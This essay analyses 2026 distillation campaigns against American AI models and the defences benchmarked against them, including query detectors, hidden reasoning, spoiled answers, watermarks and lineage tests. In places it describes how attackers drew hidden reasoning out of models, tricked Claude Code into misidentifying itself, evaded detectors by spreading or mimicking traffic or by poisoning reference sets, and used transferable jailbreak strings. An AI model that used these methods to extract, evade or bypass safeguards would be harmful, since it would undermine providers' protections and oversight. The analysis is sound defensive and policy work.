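The advisory says the companies used the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms that rent out the same models, and aggregators, which offer many models in one place and automatically obscure who is asking. To get around the ban on customers in China, they also used "transfer stations", the Chinese grey market in resold access. To save money, they bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another. They also checked the quality of the answers in case a provider was deliberately degrading them.

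The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is "the critical core" of these companies' work rather than a supplement to it. They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale doesn't show how much the collected material contributed to the models. A developer may train a base model on 18 trillion tokens, the figure used in the earlier cost estimate, and five billion tokens are less than 0.03% of that. A small amount of material can still matter a great deal late in training, as DeepSeek's 800,000 samples did for its smaller models. Establishing that distillation is the core would require knowing how the models perform without it.

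The agencies' criticism of DeepSeek's budget has the same problem. DeepSeek quoted a training cost of $5.6 million for V3, the model on which it built R1. The agencies call this figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. At the prices assumed earlier, 800,000 long answers would cost about $162,000, which would add only 3% to DeepSeek's figure. The criticism makes more sense if the agencies mean what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data itself.

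### Models that did not exist yet

The advisory also makes claims that anyone can check. It says DeepSeek took training data for R1 and V3 from 12 American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025. It dates R1 to early 2025.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, so neither model's answers can have helped to train that version of R1. Both models also came out after the period the agencies give. Most of the models on the list came out after R1, including all the Claude models, the oldest of which, Claude 3.7, appeared in February 2025. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the model listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available in time.

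There is a fairly innocent explanation. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept the V3 name for new versions until December, so answers from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have gone into a late version of V3. The agencies may have listed every model that DeepSeek was seen using under its two best-known model names. The entry for MiniMax suggests something similar. It lists Gemini 3 Pro as a source for M2, which came out about three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro, although later versions of M2 followed.

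The mismatch makes the list unreliable evidence of how R1 was made, although DeepSeek could still have used GPT-4o's answers to train the original R1. The errors also lower confidence in the rest of the advisory, because whoever reviewed it could have caught them by searching for release dates, and outsiders can't check the claims that rest on secret or private records.

Some entries are not clearly wrongdoing. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI offers free for others to download and adapt. The agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write and review its own software. That may have broken Anthropic's rules on access from China, but using a model to write a program differs from training another model on its answers. The agencies also say MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

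No court has resolved such questions. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies had lobbied the government instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

### Other people's conversations

On 10 September, Anthropic published a wider report on misuse of its models. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises the part on copying, which describes seven campaigns detected since February. Anthropic attributed the largest campaign, with 151 million exchanges between May and July, to operators affiliated with Alibaba who were trying to obtain Claude's reasoning.

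This total and the 28.8 million in the June letter cover overlapping periods, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. If both figures describe the same operation, at least 122 million exchanges took place after 5 June, at more than three times the earlier daily rate. Alibaba's operators may have sped up despite the accusation, or Anthropic may have become better at finding them.

Anthropic also reported a change in where the questions came from. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, had fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude and trained on the responses. In other cases, companies passed users' requests to Claude without telling the users. Some of the conversations contained sensitive information about individuals, multinational companies and organisations linked to governments.

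Companies also bought conversations that resellers had saved without their customers' knowledge. Such a company may never query Claude itself, so Anthropic's records would show only ordinary use by the reseller's customers.

Anthropic (2026) mentions in an overview of the cases that one of the distillation campaigns involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, its most powerful. This is consistent with the agencies' claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3, but it does not show what data Moonshot actually used.

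OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* followed on 30 September. The campaign targeted the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, and the company first noticed it in early July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from about 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI said it had fully stopped the campaign.

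OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were responsible for a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it did not know whether all of it was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot. OpenAI told him it was withholding further details for security reasons. Moonshot had not commented when his article appeared. OpenAI's attribution is therefore weaker than the one made in February by Anthropic, which described the kind of records it used to identify each company. In November, OpenAI set out further defences against such campaigns.

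### Ordinary-looking customers

These campaigns have something in common with human-like denial of service. In both, one operator spreads a large amount of activity over many accounts or sessions so that none of them attracts attention. The published figures give a rough idea of how thinly the copiers spread it:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts or users | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | 16 million | 24,000 | about 670 |
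| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | about 1,150, or 26 a day |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | up to about 850 in a day |
| OpenAI's case, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | about 4 |

It is normal for a customer to ask Claude 26 questions a day, or for a ChatGPT user to send four prompts in two days. A per-account request limit strict enough to stop either would also block ordinary users.

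On Alibaba's busiest day, however, each account averaged about one exchange every 100 seconds, day and night, based on the peak reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. No person chats at that rate around the clock, but a programmer who leaves several agents running might generate as much traffic, because each step an agent takes is a separate exchange.

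The average number of exchanges per account can also hide a lot of variation. Anthropic wrote that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If there were fewer than 1,000, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, about five times the average for the three companies together, and the other accounts would have averaged less than 670. Because the resellers mixed in requests from unrelated customers, some of the accounts may also have carried ordinary traffic.

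Spreading the questions more thinly takes more accounts. To collect 800,000 answers, an attacker needs about 1,200 accounts at 670 exchanges each, but 200,000 accounts at four each. An attacker who floods a website at a human pace faces a similar trade-off, but someone copying a model has an advantage because the questions don't all have to arrive at once. An account can be used for months if nobody notices it, and it only has to look like a customer, which on an API is usually another program.

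Copiers have to ask questions that are useful to them, which makes them easier to detect. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, which would not be suspicious on its own. Variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests in synchronised patterns. The accounts therefore stood out as a group even though each looked harmless.

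Passing on real users' conversations removes much of this weakness, because the questions have the variety, mistakes and odd timing of real customers. A filter that looks only at the requests can do little against them, so the provider has to rely on other evidence, such as payment details and network addresses. An attacker who wants to overload a service could use the same method only by finding many real people with questions to ask.

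### How much the copiers gained

Almost all of the evidence comes from companies that compete with the accused or from a government that wants to stay ahead of China. In its February post, Anthropic argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for US restrictions on chip exports, which it has long supported, and that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models. These interests don't make Anthropic's records false, but they gave it a reason to present them in the most alarming way, and nobody outside the company has audited them.

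An analyst named Qian told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that belief in the accusations was shaping how Washington saw the technology race, "whether fully substantiated or not".

The White House has been less sure than the joint advisory of what copying achieves. In April, Kratsios wrote that the copiers could not reproduce the full abilities of American models but could make similar ones and sell them for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also argued that their abilities might not hold up as detection improved. Shen mentions that some researchers credited K3's performance to Moonshot's own technical innovations.

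There appears to be no independent estimate of how much copying improved any of these companies' models. Only the companies could compare their models with versions trained without answers from the American models.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much each company learned. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were steps in tasks of 50 steps each, they would amount to 260,000 tasks. If only one task in five succeeded, as in *Gym-Anything*, MiniMax would have been left with 52,000 useful demonstrations. That could still teach a model a lot about programming and using tools, since *Gym-Anything* collected only about 2,000. MiniMax had nearly 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, but DeepSeek might still have learned more, because the grades it got from Claude may have been more useful to it than ordinary answers.

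## Detecting, spoiling and tracing attempts to copy a model

A provider can counter attempts to copy its model by looking for suspicious questions, changing its answers so that a surrogate learns less from them, or examining a finished model for signs that its developer used those answers.

### Six attacks on the same model

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) benchmarks ten defences of all these kinds. Before testing the defences, the researchers ran six attacks against an open model with 70 billion parameters, using one with 8 billion as the surrogate. The attacker saw only text. Most of the attacks used a shared pool of questions, 80% of which were prompts people had typed to chatbots.

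With 1,000 questions each, the attacks produced these surrogates:

| Attack | What the surrogate learns from | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | the victim's full answers | 61.1% | 0.337 |
| SODA | pairs that rank the victim's answer above the surrogate's | 61.1% | 0.338 |
| Model Leeching | the bare answer, cut out of the victim's text | 61.1% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | full answers to questions generated from three starting ones | 59.1% | 0.349 |
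| LoRD | comparisons of the victim's answers with the surrogate's attempts | 57.4% | 0.289 |
| GAD | a second model that tries to tell the two apart | 55.8% | 0.148 |

Accuracy is the average over six standard tests. Fidelity here measures how closely the surrogate's text resembles the victim's. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated texts would score about 0. The surrogate trained with Model Leeching solved as many problems as the one trained with SeqKD, but its text did not resemble the victim's.

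Asking more questions hardly helped. SeqKD's surrogate scored 60.7% after 100 questions and 60.5% after 10,000, while its fidelity fell from 0.343 to 0.139 and its output became repetitive. Model Leeching's accuracy fell from 61.7% to 56.3%.

These results suggest that the surrogates learned very little. With 100 questions, SeqKD's training adjusted the surrogate's weights only three or four times, so the 60.7% must be close to its score before training, which Liu, Zhao and colleagues don't report. A defence can't take away an ability that the surrogate never gained, so the benchmark is a better test of defences that inspect questions than of those that change answers.

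### Watching the questions

In 2019, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues published PRADA, an early detector for services that classify images. It measures how far each new query is from the nearest earlier one. For ordinary customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, and PRADA flags accounts whose distances don't.

PRADA does not work on text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, found that it raised an alarm on 51.6% of ordinary users and only 49.0% of attackers. Their own detector, from June 2026, compares whole batches of queries with normal traffic, because any one of an attacker's questions may be perfectly ordinary:

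1. A small language model turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The provider collects past queries that it believes are honest.
3. The detector takes a new batch, usually of 1,500 queries, and computes its maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from honest batches of the same size.
4. It raises an alarm if the result is higher than 95% of the values that honest batches produce when compared with each other.

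The discrepancy is

MMD² = avg k(x, x′) + avg k(y, y′) − 2 × avg k(x, y)

where *x* and *x′* are different queries from an honest batch, *y* and *y′* are different queries from the new batch, and *k* is a measure of similarity between 0 and 1. If honest queries have an average similarity of 0.3 to each other, another honest batch gives 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0, apart from chance variation. An attacker's queries might be more alike, with an average of 0.5, and have a similarity of 0.25 to honest ones. The result is then 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.3.

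Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector on 14 pairs of attack and normal queries. It caught every batch that came entirely from an attacker and flagged 0.3% of honest batches. It caught 93.7% of batches with 10% attack queries and 59.0% of those with 5%. One older method caught 70.5% at the 5% level but flagged 14.2% of honest batches.

The detector weakens quickly as the attacker's share of the batch, ρ, falls, because the expected MMD² is ρ² times its value for a pure attack. At 5%, the 0.3 in the example shrinks to 0.00075, which chance differences between honest batches can easily hide. Larger batches reduce those differences. On five of the pairs, the detector caught 1.2% of batches with 5% attack queries when batches held 100 queries, and 74.4% when they held 1,500.

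Attackers can avoid tests of individual accounts by spreading their questions over many accounts. In the campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September, each user sent about four prompts in two days, too few to test any account separately. The provider could test all its traffic together, but the attacker's share would be tiny. The campaign described in Anthropic's June letter averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. On a service with 100 million exchanges a day, that would be 0.64% of the traffic, and the expected MMD² would be about 1/24,000 of its value for traffic made up only of the attack.

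Linking accounts restores some of the detector's power. Suppose a provider uses shared payment details or network addresses to group 375 accounts that have sent four questions each, which together fill a batch of 1,500. If nine in ten of the accounts are innocent, attack queries make up 10% of the batch, and at the rates in the tests the detector has a 93.7% chance of flagging the batch. But the alarm applies to the whole group, and banning every account in it would cut off almost 340 innocent customers.

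OpenAI bans whole networks of linked accounts, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and shares signs of distillation campaigns with other providers. These figures don't show how many of the banned accounts belonged to honest customers.

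An attacker can also choose questions that resemble normal traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong tried this against a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Detection at the 5% level fell from 84% to 70%, but the surrogate's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%, where guessing would score about 50%. At the 10% level and above, the detector still caught every batch.

A patient attacker might do better by slipping queries into the reference set that the provider uses to define normal traffic. When 5% of the reference queries came from the attacker, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest batches and only 0.3% of batches in which 5% of the queries were attacks. A provider that discovers a long-running campaign therefore has to remove the attacker's queries from the reference set as well as ban the accounts.

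The same detector faced a harder test in the October benchmark, in which two of its three developers took part. It caught all 20 batches from QEDKS, which generates its own questions, but none of the 20 from SeqKD, which used questions from the shared pool. Another detector, SEAT, caught all the QEDKS batches and one from SeqKD. PRADA caught one batch in total and wrongly flagged one of four honest ones. Each batch held only 50 queries, and the detectors might have done better with larger batches. But the queries in the June tests were also easier to tell apart, because some of the attacks sent passages from Wikipedia to services that normally received film reviews.

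These detectors recognise unusual questions rather than copying itself, so they would probably miss a copier who passes on real users' conversations, as Anthropic says some companies did.

### Hiding the reasoning

Providers already withhold reasoning traces. In Jiang's DistillGuard experiments, removing the traces from a teacher model's answers cut the mathematics score of a student model trained on them by more than half. This was the only defence Jiang tested that did much damage. Paraphrasing the teacher's answers barely affected the student, and planting errors in them mainly made the student worse at conversation.

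Attackers respond by trying to make the model reveal its hidden reasoning, including the reasoning behind earlier answers. Some services give customers an encrypted copy of that reasoning, which the customer's program sends back with the next question so that the model can continue where it stopped. Javaheri and colleagues cite research in which a cheaper model from the same family reproduced the reasoning in such a copy word for word. In the campaign against OpenAI, the operators manipulated the model into reproducing its reasoning, and they likewise did not break any encryption.

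In November 2026, OpenAI published the results of its own tests of how well its models resist this. Webindia123 gives the average success rates:

| Reasoning the attacker wants | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

According to 新智元, six AI models carried out the attacks and adapted them to the model's defences. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes two of OpenAI's changes. A classifier now checks whether a model has copied its reasoning into the instructions it sends to outside tools. If a customer edits an earlier message, the API also discards the reasoning that followed it, so an attacker can't alter a conversation to draw out old reasoning.

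The changes cut an attacker's best success rate by a factor of 60, from 54.0% for earlier reasoning to 0.9% for current reasoning. The rate for earlier reasoning fell by a factor of 270, to 0.2%, but that overstates the protection because an attacker will choose the easier target. If attempts succeed independently at the best rates, collecting 10,000 traces used to take about 18,500 attempts and now takes about 1.1 million, which would be expensive and hard to hide.

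The figures are averages from the company's own tests, and a real attacker would repeat whichever method worked best. They also cover only attempts to extract the exact reasoning. Customers can still see summaries, and Javaheri and colleagues' surrogates learned almost as much from traces rebuilt from them. A provider could shorten the visible answers too, but Javaheri and colleagues point out that leaving steps out of a proof harms an honest researcher as much as an attacker.

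### What customers lose when reasoning is hidden

O'Shei argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them to check what their agents are doing. The reasoning trace is not completely reliable, but it often gives the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. For example, a company might tell an agent to free disk space without touching the backups. If the trace shows the agent deciding that last month's backup is unnecessary, the company can stop it before it deletes anything. A summary might mention only that the agent is looking for large files.

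OpenAI does not appear to have replied to this objection directly. It argues for hiding the traces on safety grounds, warning that a copied model could have the original's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology without its safeguards. That may justify the policy overall, but it doesn't help a customer whose agent is misbehaving.

Customers can also check an agent by recording every action it takes and requiring a person to approve dangerous ones. The provider can monitor the full traces on their behalf, though it may not know what a particular customer has forbidden. More detailed summaries would help customers, but they would also help a copier rebuild the reasoning. A provider could instead show full traces only to customers it has verified, which would raise the same objections as other identity checks.

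### Answers that teach badly

A provider can also leave its answers visible but make them worse to learn from. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced the best-known method, which changes how the model picks each token. The provider uses a small stand-in for the attacker's student to estimate how much harm training on each possible token would do, then makes the harmful tokens more likely:

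new probability ∝ p × exp(λh)

Here *p* is the token's normal probability, *h* is the estimated harm and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the next word is "so" with a probability of 60% or "therefore" with a probability of 40%. If *h* is 1 for "therefore" and 0 for "so", and λ is 0.5, the probability of "therefore" rises to about 52%. Either word suits a human reader, but other substitutions can make the model's answers worse, and a higher λ makes them worse still.

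*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method could reduce a student's accuracy on school mathematics by about 40%, while also reducing the teacher's by 20%. That is already a large loss for honest customers. The result also assumes that the attacker asks each question only once and trains on whatever answer comes back.

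Libon and colleagues also tested attackers with slightly more freedom. The altered answers often contained repeated passages, and deleting these recovered much of the lost accuracy. Attackers who could send twice as many queries, and ask again when an answer was wrong, recovered almost all of it at the three weakest settings tested. Where the API also let attackers choose how the model's answer began, supplying a single word raised the student's accuracy by about another five percentage points. Some providers offer this feature, but Anthropic removed it from Claude starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

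They argue that it is reasonable to assume an attacker can send extra queries, because the defence forces honest customers to send them too. If a spoiled model answers 70% of questions correctly, a customer who needs a right answer has to ask at least 1.4 times on average. An attacker who behaves like this customer can retry as often. But both must be able to recognise a wrong answer, which is easy in school mathematics but hard in many other subjects, where the defence may work better.

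Javaheri and colleagues tested the method against an attacker who continues training with reinforcement learning. They spoiled the answers at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students taught at the two weaker strengths did almost as well as one taught on normal answers, and better than one trained by reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm, mainly because the teacher had become so bad. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any provider would accept even the 10% loss.

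Two other defences change the answers in different ways. DOGe retrains part of the provider's model so that its answers stay correct but mislead a student. Trace rewriting has a model reword each finished answer before the customer receives it, which takes extra time and computation. The October benchmark tested all three methods with a victim of 72 billion parameters and a surrogate of 7 billion. The table shows the change in the surrogate's accuracy, in percentage points:

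| Attack | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| QEDKS | −3.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| SODA | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Spoiling the answers had a sizeable effect only on QEDKS, which also trained its surrogate with about four times as many adjustments as SeqKD and a learning rate ten times as high. The effects on the other two attacks may therefore be small only because their surrogates learned little from any answers, spoiled or not. Liu, Zhao and colleagues did not measure how much the changes harmed honest users.

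Attackers who notice that answers have been spoiled can discard them or switch to another provider. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for hard-to-detect ways to spoil reasoning traces. The changes must escape the attacker's notice as well as mislead the student model and preserve the answer for customers.

Diao and colleagues seek a defence that works without harming honest users, which they call lossless anti-distillation sampling. A strictly lossless method has to give every possible answer the same probability as the undefended model does. The surrogate's expected training loss then stays the same too, so the provider can only change how the answers depend on one another. For example, it could make the same random choices whenever a question recurs, so that an attacker who asks it 100 times gets the same answer each time. That would frustrate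 a customer who wants several drafts of a letter, and it would do nothing against an attacker who asks each question once.

Honeypot knowledge is false information that a provider plants for copiers to learn. Anthropic appears to have used something similar. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code showed that Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, silently added descriptions of invented tools to the model's instructions. A surrogate trained on records of those sessions might try to use tools that don't exist.

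Planted facts can also serve as evidence of copying. If a provider invents 20 facts, and an unrelated model would give each invented answer 1% of the time, the chance that such a model repeats five or more is about one in 730,000. But an honest customer who receives an invented fact may believe it. The provider can limit the harm by planting facts only in answers to accounts it already suspects, though any innocent customers among them would still get false information.

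### Hidden marks

A provenance signal does not stop anyone from copying a model. It is meant to let the provider prove the copying afterwards. In one common design, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which quarter of the vocabulary the model should slightly favour next. A reader doesn't notice, but a surrogate trained on enough of the text may pick up the same preferences. The provider then has the suspect model write *N* tokens, counts how many are favoured ones, *G*, and calculates

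z = (G − N/4) / √(3N/16)

About 2,500 of 10,000 tokens from an unrelated model should be favoured. If the suspect model produces 2,700, *z* is 4.6, and the chance of a result at least that high from an unrelated model (the p-value) is about one in 500,000.

The October benchmark tested a signal of this kind, called Radioactivity, and two others. None left a convincing mark. ADFP's p-values were all above 0.8, and GINSEW, which hides a wave-like pattern in the model's choices, scored almost zero. For SeqKD's surrogate, Radioactivity's p-value was 0.32 with marked answers and 0.36 with unmarked ones. The surrogate trained on only 1,000 answers, so these results are weak evidence that marks never survive. An attacker with hundreds of thousands of answers might absorb much more of the signal.

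The result of testing Radioactivity on the QEDKS surrogate is more worrying, because the p-value was almost the same whether the surrogate was trained on marked answers (about one in 39 million) or unmarked ones (one in 38 million). Either value looks like overwhelming proof of a mark, so the provider would have claimed to find one that was never there. One possible reason is that the formula treats every token as independent, so a model that often repeats a phrase can score highly if the phrase happens to contain favoured tokens. A provider should therefore run the same test on models that cannot have learned the mark, and distrust the result if the test finds the mark in them too.

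An attacker can try to remove a mark by rewording the answers before training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested an automatic paraphraser and translation into French and back. For SeqKD, paraphrasing raised Radioactivity's p-value from 0.31 to 0.53, and translation raised it to 0.80. Even 0.31 was no evidence of copying, so the attacker had no need to reword the answers. Across the three kinds of signal, paraphrasing reduced the surrogate's accuracy by 0.1 to 3.6 percentage points, and translation reduced it by 5.2 to 11.4.

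### Lineage tests and false accusations

A provider that did not mark its answers can still compare a suspect model's behaviour with that of its own model. DuFFin, the tenth defence in the benchmark, measured how often the two models agreed on 508 multiple-choice questions. The three surrogates agreed with the victim 25.2%, 25.4% and 46.7% of the time. Four models that had not copied the victim agreed with it 27.8%, 36.0%, 54.7% and 70.5% of the time.

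The test therefore ranked most of the innocent models above the copies. Its ROC-AUC was 0.167, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A threshold low enough to catch even the most similar copy would also have flagged two innocent models.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to DuFFin. Three of the four innocent models came from the victim's developer, Alibaba, and probably shared some of the victim's training data. One of them was the surrogates' starting point, and two of the surrogates had changed little from it. But real suspects may also resemble the victim without being copies of it, because developers train on many of the same web pages and start from the same open models.

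Even a reliable match can show only that a model learned from marked text, not who collected that text or whether the model's developer knew where it came from. To show who collected it, the provider would need its own account and payment records.

Testing more suspects also produces more false accusations. If a provider tests 1,000 unrelated models and accuses every developer whose model has a p-value below 0.01, it will make about ten false accusations. Liu, Zhao and colleagues also cite research on forged evidence. A surrogate that has learned a provider's mark may reproduce it in everything it writes, so anyone who trains on that text could end up with a marked model without ever using the provider's service.

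## What the attacks put at risk

When a service is overloaded, people can't use it. Brundage and colleagues warned in 2018 that a crowd of automated visitors might also push a service into a less secure state. This can happen when the crowd uses up resources that a security check needs. The system then either rejects whatever it can't check (failing closed) or lets it through (failing open). Failing open lets real customers keep using the service, so it is tempting wherever an outage would be expensive.

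### Checks that fail under load

A switch in an office network keeps a table of which device is connected to which socket, so that it can deliver each message only to its recipient. In an old attack, the attacker fills this table by sending the switch thousands of invented device addresses. Many switches then send messages for any device missing from the table to every socket, including the attacker's.

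Web browsers have had a similar weakness. A browser can ask a server whether the issuer of a website's security certificate has cancelled it, but browsers have commonly accepted the certificate if no answer arrived. An attacker who could block the answer could keep using a stolen certificate.

People also remove protections to get a service running again. In November 2025, an internal error at Cloudflare took down many websites that relied on the company to filter their traffic. *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (Krebs, 2025) reports that some owners rerouted their visitors around Cloudflare, which brought the sites back but left them without its filters. An attacker who caused an outage could expect some owners to do the same.

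Overloading an AI service puts its safety filters at risk. These are often separate models that read questions and answers and block dangerous ones. An overloaded provider might run them on fewer requests, or switch to a smaller model that refuses less reliably. There is no known public case of overload leading to either.

A provider would also gain little by dropping its filters. In the earlier example, 1,200 sessions with long answers used up an AI service's spare capacity. If switching off the filters freed enough computation for another 100,000 tokens a second, the attacker would need 1,500 sessions instead.

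Attackers can target the filter itself. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and Mao found texts of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3, an open safety filter, reject more than 97% of legitimate requests. The attacker must first get the text into other people's requests, for example by tampering with a template that an application adds to each one. If the filter suddenly rejects almost every request, its owner may well turn it off.

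### Do copied models spread danger?

The main safety argument against model extraction has four premises:

1. A surrogate can learn dangerous abilities from the victim model's answers.
2. It does not also acquire the victim's refusals or the monitoring around it.
3. The copier releases the surrogate or uses it to do harm.
4. The copier would not soon have had the same abilities anyway.

If all four are true, copying gives more people dangerous abilities, earlier and with fewer restraints.

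The best evidence that abilities transfer is for hacking. In OpenAI's experiment, a student model trained on another model's reasoning got better at exploiting weaknesses in software. Providers answer many security questions because defenders need the same skills, so a copier can collect plenty of material. But if a provider refuses to explain how to make a pathogen for a biological weapon, the copier has no explanation to train on, although the surrogate may still get better at scientific reasoning in general.

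Monitoring doesn't transfer to a copied model, because it runs on the provider's machines. Refusals might, since a surrogate trained on real users' conversations will see some and may learn to imitate them, unless the copier removes them. Anthropic wrote that copied models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", but cited no tests. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* states that research suggests distillation can weaken safety training.

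Some indirect evidence supports this. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the training material is harmless. In CTGT's experiment, student models trained to answer financial questions did not pick up the censorship of their Chinese teacher model. If refusals behave like censorship, a surrogate trained only on programming tasks won't learn them either.

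Tests of the accused companies' models have found weak safeguards. In January 2025, Cisco's *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* reported that DeepSeek-R1 complied with all 50 harmful requests when testers used an automated method to bypass refusals. The US government's later *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) found that an updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing them, compared with 8% for American models.

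These results don't show that copying caused the weakness. In Cisco's test, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which nobody had accused of being a copy, complied 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o complied 86% of the time. A company that trains a model by itself can also neglect its safeguards. Both tests are old, and the companies have since released many new models.

Even good safeguards may not last once a model's weights are public. Investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), working with the House select committee on China, reported in November that removing the safeguards from an open model from Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computation. This weakens the argument about lost refusals, because much of the damage comes from releasing the weights, and a surrogate that had inherited every refusal would cost only slightly more to misuse.

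Several of the accused companies release their models' weights. According to the committees, the US standards institute NIST identified the Z.AI model as the most capable open model for cyberattacks so far. An American developer reported that the Z.AI model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees also cite public reports that someone used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026.

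There is also evidence of military use. CNAS describes a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan that worked with a company on a system powered by DeepSeek. None of these cases shows that the harmful ability came from an American model's answers. An attacker could have used an open model built without copying.

It is unclear whether the copiers would soon have had the abilities anyway. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason that Chinese developers keep up. Toner directs a security research centre at Georgetown University and served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet its models are among China's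 most powerful.

The size of DeepSeek's collection supports this. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek's share would then be 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the 6.4 billion that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to train R1 on worked examples. But DeepSeek may have made other requests that Anthropic didn't detect, or queried other companies' models.

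More recent reporting suggests that copying does save time. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but an anonymous source cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributed its delay partly to better defences against distillation. The source added that new US limits on computing power could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it says matches much larger models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese documents, also describes increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to make up for a shortage of chips.

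The available evidence therefore fits a delay of months better than one of years. According to CNAS, measuring the effect directly would take training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A delay of months could still be valuable if providers and governments used it to find and fix weaknesses in important software.

### Practising on the copy

A surrogate can also help someone attack the original, because inputs that fool the copy often fool the victim model too.

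In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues used 6,400 queries to train a copy of a commercial model that recognised handwritten digits. They then changed pictures slightly until the copy misread them. The original misread 84% of the same pictures. In similar attacks, models hosted by Amazon and Google misread 96% and 89% of the altered pictures.

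Attacks on language models transfer less reliably. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used open models to find strings of text that stop models from refusing requests. The strings worked up to 88% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 54% on GPT-4, but only 2% on Claude 2. One of the open models had been trained on ChatGPT conversations, which the researchers suggested might explain why OpenAI's models were more vulnerable.

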